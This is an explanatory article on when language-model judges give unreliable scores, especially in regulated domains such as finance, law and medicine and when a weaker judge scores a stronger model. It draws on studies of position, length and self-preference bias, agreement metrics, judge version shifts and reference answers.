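# When Not to Use a Language Model as a Judge: Regulated Domains and Judges Weaker than the Model They Score

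## How a language model scores another model's work

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM that a person prompts to score, label or compare the outputs of an AI system, called the model under test. Researchers use LLM judges because much of what a model writes has no single correct wording. A few lines of code can check whether a multiple-choice answer is "C", but not whether a letter about a mortgage is clear, accurate and suited to its reader.

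Before LLM judges, there were two main ways to score a model's output. Word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count how much of a human-written text reappears in the output, which is quick and repeatable but reveals little about an open-ended answer. Human graders do much better but cost far more. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judge as a third option and defines it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being scored, C is everything else in the prompt (the question, the instructions, any scoring criteria, any correct answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Beyond x and C, the judge has only what it learned in training. Newer "agentic" judges can also run code or look things up before giving a verdict.

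### From question to score

Much current practice follows *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). One of its examples is to find the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One model answered $115 and another $295.

The researchers put the question and both answers into a prompt for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They told GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. They asked for a short explanation, followed by a letter indicating the winner or a tie. GPT-4 correctly wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 but gave the total as $295 instead of $280, and declared the second answer the winner.

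The right total is $280, so both answers were wrong and each had a ground-truth score of zero. The ground-truth score is the score an output deserves, as determined by qualified experts, a known answer or a mechanical check. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the answers, it got $280. Apparently, the wrong answers in the prompt had led the model to make a mistake in arithmetic it could do.

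A script then turns the judge's verdicts into a score, which is all that a leaderboard shows. If the judge picks winners, the script reads the letter in each verdict and calculates the model's win rate, its share of wins over all questions and opponents. If the judge gives grades, the script averages them. MT-Bench, the test set from the same paper, has 80 questions with a follow-up each, so a model's score is the mean of 160 grades on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the open model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

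*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as the combination of the model and its version, the prompt, the criteria, the scale, the decoding settings (which control randomness) and the pass threshold. On that view, a check of the judge applies only to the combination the researchers tested.

### Formats

In single grading, the judge receives one output and returns a score or a label. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 190 for twenty. Single grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

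In rubric grading, the judge scores each output against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of being asked about its quality in general. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, uses an LLM judge with weighted criteria written by experts. One of its legal categories covers whether the answer identifies the law of the right jurisdiction. *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, has 12,337 criteria, about 19 per task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a finding that judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones.

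Any of these formats can include a reference answer, which is a correct answer that the judge compares the output with. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer to be graded, in that order. It grades the answer on a rubric that follows the steps of a German legal opinion. Judging without a reference answer is called reference-free, and the judge then has to decide for itself what counts as a correct answer.

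In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions, each in both answer orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that number to six, and showing it a reference answer cut it to three. GPT-4 had written the reference answer itself before seeing the answers it was judging, so this method can only help with questions the judge can solve.

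### Why judges spread

Cost and speed are the obvious reasons to use a language model as a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five current LLM judges in October 2026. They cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments and took roughly three to six seconds for each one. By comparison, *LexRubric* paid each legal expert $44.10 to $73.50 per task to write a reference answer and rubric. That fee covers writing rather than grading, but even the lower figure would buy about 6,000 judgments from the most expensive of the five judges.

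Zheng and colleagues persuaded many people to use LLM judges, which low cost alone would not have done. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 chose the same winner as a human in 85% of cases, and two humans chose the same winner in 81%. This "over 80% agreement" became the standard argument for LLM judges. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

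The 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in strength and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Overall agreement has barely changed since. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of spring 2026, and found agreement of 79% to 85% on MT-Bench. Disagreement among human raters probably explains part of this limit.

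### Common biases

A judge with position bias tends to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt rather than its quality. A judge with length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, tends to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. A judge with self-preference tends to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models.

Early judges had a severe position bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for judges from 2026, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for the older GPT-4o. Some small, cheap models still have the bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B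 favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

Length bias has partly reversed. In 2023, when an answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases. All five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested mark padding down, enough that a padded answer can lose to a worse one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the model, with Llama 3.3 70B strongly favouring longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring shorter ones.

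The evidence on self-preference is more mixed. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they thought they had too little data to determine whether the models favored their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this bias particularly worrying because it can directly undermine a comparison between models.

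### Measuring a judge against experts

Suppose experts mark 100 outputs as correct or wrong, and an LLM judge passes or fails the same 100. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, according to experts | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong, according to experts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, 76 out of 80, or 95%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong outputs that it fails, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The agreement rate is the share of all outputs on which the judge's score equals the ground-truth score, 88 out of 100, or 88%. Judge bias, in the statistical sense, is the judge's average score for a model minus that model's true average score. The judge passes 84 of the 100 outputs and 80 are correct, so its bias is +4 percentage points.

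Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.88. The chance agreement pₑ is what two graders would reach if each passed outputs at random at their own overall rate. Both would pass an output with probability 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 and both would fail it with probability 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032, so pₑ = 0.704. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement alone can mislead, because a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts on 80 outputs but have a kappa of 0.

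Kappas and agreement rates are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench alongside agreement rates of 79% to 85%, and they attribute the gap to chance. But their agreement rates exclude items that humans judged a tie, while their kappas seem to include them. With a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, which is above the reported range.

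### What the verdict is for

How good a judge has to be depends on what someone will do with its verdicts. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with LLM judges, takes this point from measurement theory, which treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted in a particular context, not of the test itself. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability (whether scores are stable) and neglected validity (whether they reflect what they are supposed to measure). Developers use verdicts to train models and filter training data, as well as in evaluation, where verdicts have five main uses.

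The least demanding use is detecting change between versions of a system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes regression tests, which are made up of tasks the system already handles. The pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop signals that something broke. The judge mainly has to get the direction of the change right. If the model in the table improved from 80 correct outputs to 90, a judge with the same error rates would show passes rising from 84 to about 90, roughly half the true gain.

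To rank models, the judge must treat them alike. Suppose a rival model gets 78 outputs right but makes more persuasive mistakes, so the judge passes 60% of those mistakes instead of 40%. The judge would then pass about 87 of the rival's outputs and rank it above the better model.

An absolute score, such as the share of tax questions that a chatbot answers correctly, needs to be accurate in itself, but it includes the judge's full bias. High agreement doesn't remove that bias because, as *Dear Algo* points out, agreement does not calibrate a numeric score.

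A release decision turns the score into a pass or fail. If the rule requires 82% correct, the model in the table passes with a judged score of 84%, even though its true score is 80% and it should have failed. The same four-point error would not have changed the result for a model at 95%.

The last use is deciding about a single person or case, such as whether an answer about a drug dose should reach a particular patient. Errors can't average out in a single decision. Of the 84 outputs that the judge passed, 8 were wrong, and a quarter of those it failed were fine. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge can be good at comparing models over many prompts but bad at picking the best answer to one prompt, or the reverse. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines gates where a judge's score decides whether a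 response passes, and shows that two established measures of decision quality do not estimate how often the gate is right.

Using an LLM as a judge is especially risky in two situations. The first is evaluation in regulated domains such as medicine, law and finance, where a biased score can harm someone or breach a rule, and where a verdict may decide a release or an individual case. The second is when a cheaper or older model scores a strong new one. Teams do this to save money and to keep new scores comparable with old ones, but the judge may be marking answers to questions it would get wrong. The two situations can overlap. *BenGER* uses a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, as its main judge of answers to legal problems, and the researchers checked its grades against those of several human graders.

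## Why high agreement with experts is not enough

The effect of an LLM judge's errors on a model's score depends on how many there are and whether they raise or lower the score. An agreement rate measures only how many there are, yet people usually defend a judge with this rate. They have experts score a sample of outputs, find that the judge gives the same score in, say, 90% of cases, and let it score everything else.

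### The judge-bias formula

A judge that passes or fails outputs can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a wrong output, which raises the model's score, or fail a correct one, which lowers it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, express judge bias as the difference between the two:

JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the model's true score, and p and q are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The share of all outputs that are wrong but pass is (1 − q)(1 − b), and the share that are correct but fail is (1 − p)b. The agreement rate is bp + (1 − b)q, so the disagreement rate is the sum of these two error shares. The bias is the difference between them.

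Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and the same judge scores both. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 900 | 860 |
| Correct answers that the judge fails | 90 | 17 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 10 | 83 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Judged score | 82% | about 93% |

For model A, b, p and q are all 0.90. The bias is 0.10 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = −0.08, so the judged score is 0.82. For model B, b is 0.86 and p is 0.98, but q is only 0.41. The bias is 0.59 × 0.14 − 0.02 × 0.86, or about +0.07, so the judged score is about 0.93. The judge disagrees with the experts on exactly 100 answers from each model. Model A is four points better than model B, but the judge scores it about eleven points lower. This could happen if model A phrased correct answers in unfamiliar ways and model B made fluent, confident mistakes.

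Correcting agreement for chance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's kappa is about 0.59 for model A and 0.48 for model B, even though the bias is larger for model A. The judge in the earlier table of 100 outputs also had a kappa of 0.59, but its bias was +4 points, compared with −8 for model A.

Real judges can also have the same accuracy but tend to make different kinds of errors. RAND, an American research organisation, publishes a tool that edits outputs in controlled ways, so that the right verdict is known, and then checks whether a judge reaches it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used the tool on 32 transcripts of AI agents at work, 16 edited to break a rule and 16 edited to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 correctly. Claude missed five violations and flagged one compliant transcript, while Gemini missed two violations and flagged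 four compliant transcripts. With so few transcripts the difference may be luck, but someone who needed to catch violations would want to know about it, and it doesn't show up in the 81% accuracy that both judges achieved.

### How much agreement a ranking needs

The two error shares add up to the disagreement rate, so the bias can't be larger than that rate in either direction. Dorner and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that it can be exactly that large, so at an agreement rate of r, the bias can be as high as 1 − r or as low as −(1 − r). At 90% agreement, a judged score could be ten points too high if every error is a wrong output that passes, or ten points too low if every error is a correct output that fails. The first case only requires that at least 10% of the model's outputs are wrong, and the second that at least 10% are correct.

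The judge can overrate one model and underrate another. If we know only that agreement is r for both, we can be sure of their order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). That is 30 points at 85% agreement, which is typical of good judges on MT-Bench, 20 points at 90%, 10 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to be above 99% for every model to guarantee the right ranking, unless we know more about the errors.

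This is a worst case that most judges won't come close to, but an agreement rate can't rule it out. To rule it out, an evaluator needs p and q separately for each model, and therefore expert scores for each model's outputs. Checking the judge on last year's model gives little evidence of how it will score this year's. Evaluators can also use the expert scores to correct the judge's bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, this correction can at most halve the number of expert scores needed.

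### How better models can get lower scores

Proposition 1 describes a case in which the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Each question has two possible answers, and the judge scores each model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. Every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. A model that gets those 80 and five more right scores 95, because it also matches the judge on the 15 questions both get wrong, where only one wrong answer is possible. A model that gets those 80 and 15 more right shares only five mistakes with the judge, so it scores 85. A perfect model scores 80. A model loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The judge's agreement with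 experts is 80% for all three models, so comparing agreement rates would not reveal that it ranks them in reverse order.

Few real cases are this simple. A better model usually gets some questions wrong that a worse one gets right, and when there are more than two options, two wrong answers can differ. A judge that reads an answer and its reasoning may also recognise that the answer is better than its own. Dorner and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier research in which the better of two classifiers was mostly better case by case.

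The researchers also tried a version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using models that are now old. In one demonstration, the answer key was GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right. The models under test were Claude Sonnet and several fictitious improvements on it, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. Correcting an answer lost a point whenever GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude, and the ranking was heavily distorted. A more realistic demonstration tested the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024, using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, as the key. This changed the ranking a lot but did not fully reverse it.

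### When a biased judge still ranks correctly

A strict teacher who takes five points off every exam doesn't change who comes top. In the same way, as Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge bias that is constant across models leaves their ranking unaffected. This is the best general defence of imperfect judges, and it holds more widely than it might seem. The judged score is bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), which equals

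(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

If p and q are the same for every model, the judged score rises with the true score as long as p + q is greater than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to pass a correct output than a wrong one. The bias still varies with b, but the models are ranked correctly. However, the gaps between models' scores shrink to p + q − 1 times their true size, so telling two models apart takes more questions.

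Dorner and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial judge on MMLU. Its answer key is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives a random wrong option. By the formula, models with true scores of 90% and 86% would get about 55% and 53%. The absolute scores are useless, but they found that the ranking stayed almost the same. A 60% judge with random errors can therefore rank models better than an 84% judge whose errors resemble those of the models.

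Evidence from real judges also supports the defence. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, had 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions using reference answers. Human graders agreed with each other almost perfectly on this task, so there was little doubt about the ground truth. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave scores more than ten points from the human ones. Yet the small model Mistral 7B, and a rule that only looked for the reference answer in the text, had rank correlations with humans of 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order, even though their chance-corrected agreement on individual answers was only about 0.65.

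However, the nine models in that test ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that differ greatly in ability are easy to rank. A judge's bias could also vary from one model to another. Gemma 2B scored some models higher than humans did and others much lower.

*Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models personalise their responses, replaced its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two judges agreed on 81% to 92% of items, and absolute scores shifted more than the main ranking of 11 models. A second ranking, based only on questions that had an answer, was more sensitive to the choice of judge. The benchmark scores unanswerable questions by keyword, so changing the judge does not affect those scores.

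The defence fails when p and q differ between models, which can happen for several ordinary reasons. A judge that favours its own outputs will pass more of one model's mistakes than another's. A judge that penalises padding will fail more correct answers from a wordy model. Models trained on data similar to the judge's may share its errors, which brings back the problem in Proposition 1. The judge's error rates can also differ between languages or groups of people, so two models' scores can be biased by different amounts just because the models answered different mixtures of cases.

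Evaluators who need only a ranking should check whether the judge makes the same kinds of error, at the same rates, on all the models. Equal error rates don't help when the judge is used to give an absolute score or apply a release threshold.

### Agreement depends on the test

An agreement rate also depends heavily on the outputs used to measure it. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench reflects human preferences between answers. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

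On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1% of items and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 84.8%, so the two judges looked interchangeable. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4% and Claude scored 95.6%. Llama's rank fell from fifth to about twentieth out of 21. A developer who validated Llama on MT-Bench and then used it to check facts or calculations would have badly overestimated its accuracy.

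Kappa was below raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark. The average gap was 39 points on MT-Bench (range about 34 to 41), 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Ties probably account for part of the MT-Bench gap, but the JudgeBench results are easier to interpret. Qwen 3 8B agreed with the correct label 64.5% of the time on JudgeBench, and its kappa was 0.29, which is the value the formula gives when chance agreement is 50%.

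Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeat their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. But it also had the worst position bias. Swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-worst position bias. Consistency doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent. To keep the judges comparable, the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some might do better in normal use.

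The RAND tool tests for a different weakness, sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the output being scored. Dev and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model) on four benchmarks. The benchmarks were the agent transcripts, two sets of responses to dangerous requests, and a set of school essays graded from one to six. They added blank lines or spaces, paraphrased the text, made it longer or shorter, and sometimes rewrote it to reverse the correct verdict. They then counted how often each judge gave the expected score.

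No judge was reliable across all four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a set of requests related to national security and public safety, the judges recognised a reversed response only half the time on average. On the essays, the average judge gave the expected grade between 37% and 53% of the time. The essay results are weak evidence for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does. Exact copies of the essays got the expected grade only 37.5% of the time, about as often as essays with altered spacing, so the judges may have disagreed with the original grades. The samples were also tiny, with ten items per benchmark and 16 for the agents, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

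### Replacing the judge

When companies retire old models, teams that used them as judges switch to new ones. If a team scored last year's chatbot with one judge and this year's with another, the difference between the scores reflects changes in both the chatbot and the judge. The team can't assume the judges' biases cancel out, because a different judge scored each chatbot.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the second part alone. They had successive versions of the same judge score a fixed set of 348 machine-learning research proposals. The proposals were not answers from a model under test, but keeping them fixed isolates the effect of the judge. Of three open-weight judges, the new Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The shift was fairly even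 across weak and strong proposals, which makes it close to a constant bias that a team can adjust for on average.

The new version of Gemma gave the larger pool of proposals almost the same average score as the old one did, but it was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. This may well be an improvement, since the new version was also much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Even so, no single correction can convert the old scores into the new ones, so the proposals have to be scored again.

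The new version of Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the pool. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. If a team had used the judge to select the best 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have changed 59% of the selection. The figures were 37% for Qwen and 39% for Gemma. Some of this change is ordinary noise, but the selection changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

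Scores also shifted with the newer commercial judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on the larger pool. In that pool, the two versions put a third of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and adjusting the scores reduced that share to 19%. Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 judgments on a fixed test set before switching, to find out whether to adjust the new judge's scores, rescore everything or reject the judge. They chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of the data, so these are best treated as a starting point.

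A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets with known labels. Only the upgrade from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up gave a robust gain, and only on two of the datasets. None of the steps between MiniMax releases made a significant difference, and no judge was best on every dataset. The newest MiniMax still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

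Changing the setup can change the scores even when the judge model stays the same. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied only the numerical scale on which the judge had to answer. This substantially changed the scores, and converting them to a common range did not make the scales interchangeable.

### Running the same judge twice

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested a judge without changing anything, using 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The judge was GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. It received each prompt twice, with the answers in both orders.

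Three identical runs gave the model under test 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two runs, for example from a win to a tie. An evaluator looking only at the totals would miss this instability because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in the model's favour and 49 against it.

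Most of the instability came from close calls. On a rerun, 43% of outcomes changed when the judge had rated the two answers exactly equal, compared with about 5% when it had clearly preferred one. Rerunning the judge can therefore help identify verdicts that a person should review, though a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge had a similar but stronger effect. The total score changed by only 0.18 points, while 38.3% of the outcomes changed. The choice of judge hardly matters to someone comparing the two models being scored, but it matters for more than a third of the prompts if someone uses individual verdicts as training labels or to decide which responses need a safety review.

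Small changes in the total score can also change a model's place on a leaderboard. Using the benchmark's own scoring method and its published results for 27 other models, Yorke found that the three identical runs put the model in 11th, 7th and 11th place. Several models ranked near it were within about two points of each other.

A judge's verdicts can become more repeatable without getting better. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict with no reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the judge declared a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%, and the evaluated model's score fell by four points.

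## Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

If a reference-free judge would get a question wrong, it can base its score on little except how convincing the output looks. This is the main worry about using an older or cheaper model to score a stronger one. But people call a judge "weaker" for several reasons, and some of them have little to do with how well it scores other models' outputs.

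### What "less capable" means

A team might call a judge less capable because it ranks lower on general benchmarks, costs less, answers fewer of the test questions correctly, or makes more mistakes when marking other models' answers. Marking accuracy determines whether the scores are right, but measuring it takes ground-truth scores for each model's outputs. Judge competence, the share of the test questions that the judge would answer correctly, is easier to measure because it needs only an answer key for a sample of questions. For reference-free judging, competence is also a better guide to marking accuracy than rank or price.

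A judge is less capable than the model under test if it answers fewer of the same questions correctly on its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the same measure, pairing models that argue for an answer with judges that solve fewer of the questions themselves.

A judge's price is a poor guide to its accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges. GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per thousand judgments and GPT-5.6 Sol about $6, but both scored 93.1% on JudgeBench, the set of hard pairs with one correct answer each. JEV, a service that returns a label with probabilities and no text, cost four cents per thousand and scored 78.6%, while GPT-4.1 cost nearly $2 and scored 71.7%.

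A more expensive judge may help most with graded scores. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B was no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether proofs pass or fail, at about a hundredth of the price. But Opus's grades had a rank correlation of 0.715 with human grades, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made 27 comparisons between JEV and LLM judges. JEV was clearly better in four and clearly worse in four, and the four where it was worse all used graded scales.

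A model's general rank does not show how uneven its abilities are. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but only 8% of a set of research mathematics questions, where it usually ran out of tokens before answering. Published scores can also overstate a judge's ability. Claude Sonnet scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, and 63% when they counted unfinished ones as wrong. It scored 55% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

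A judge's marking accuracy also depends on what it has to check. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when the text supplied was enough to reach a verdict, for example when checking an answer against evidence. When the judge had to work out the result itself, JEV was 7 points behind on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the judges it tested but was not the best at detecting omissions.

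### A test with finance professionals

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether judges can mark answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts under an international accounting standard. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the reference answers to those questions.

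Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or unsure, and a single error made the whole response incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. They used five of the six models as judges, excluding the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, because it could not reliably produce verdicts in the right format.

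In the pairwise test, each judge chose between a correct response and an incorrect one. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from the rest. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

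| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The last column shows that judges did well on the questions they had got wrong once they were given an expert's answer. This counts against the explanation that those questions are just harder to mark. The judges had lacked the answer, not the ability to compare two texts. The pattern was similar in single grading, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. An expert reference raised the second figure to 0.81.

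GPT-4o was the best of the six models on the finance questions, but it answered only 68% of them correctly. A judge can therefore be stronger than every model it scores and still be unreliable on about a third of the test. The problem gets worse when the model being scored is stronger than the judge, because much of that model's advantage lies in questions the judge can't answer.

Giving a judge good references can matter more than using a stronger judge. In single grading over all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o without references reached 0.47.

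The paper's April 2026 revision still uses models from 2024. Newer judges can answer more of these questions, but that doesn't show how they mark the ones they can't answer. Some evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general responses contained made-up claims, with no reference to check against. The judges agreed with human labels on 54% to 56% of responses, close to chance, though GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts an average probability of 96%. Agreement was about 69% on summaries that came with the source document. Some of the labels may be wrong, since the researchers found many bad labels in another part of the same dataset.

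### References written by the judge, and wrong references

When no expert answer is available, a team can use the judge's own solution as the reference, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. In the finance test, this raised GPT-4o's pairwise kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't.

Krumdick and colleagues also checked GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gives a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge that relied on it would mark every correct answer wrong.

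To measure the harm from wrong references, the researchers introduced a mistake into expert references that changed the final answer. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooled the results from all five judges. Average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. References taken at random from other questions gave 0.50, so a slightly wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one.

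Using GPT-4o's own answers as references, after people had confirmed that they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61. A team can therefore save time by having a model draft the references, as long as an expert checks them.

Judges don't always follow a reference, even a correct one. In one case, GPT-4o detected that a deliberately wrong reference had mixed up two kinds of retirement product, and it passed the correct answer anyway. The verdict was right, but the same behavior can lead a judge to reject a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped reference answers on four question-answering datasets and found that judges often failed to apply a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Larger models had the problem too. This could matter in tax or medicine, where the right answer may have changed since the judge was trained.

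References still help newer and stronger judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 judges and found that references raised the average agreement between them from 77% to 81%. Weaker judges gained the most accuracy, but human-edited references also helped every frontier judge in a smaller test.

### Judges marking their own answers

A model that answers a question wrongly will probably make the same mistake when it judges answers to that question, and so pass its own wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own, whatever kind of reference answer they had. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and expert references reduced it. This suggests that some self-preference comes from repeating a mistake rather than favoring a familiar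 style.

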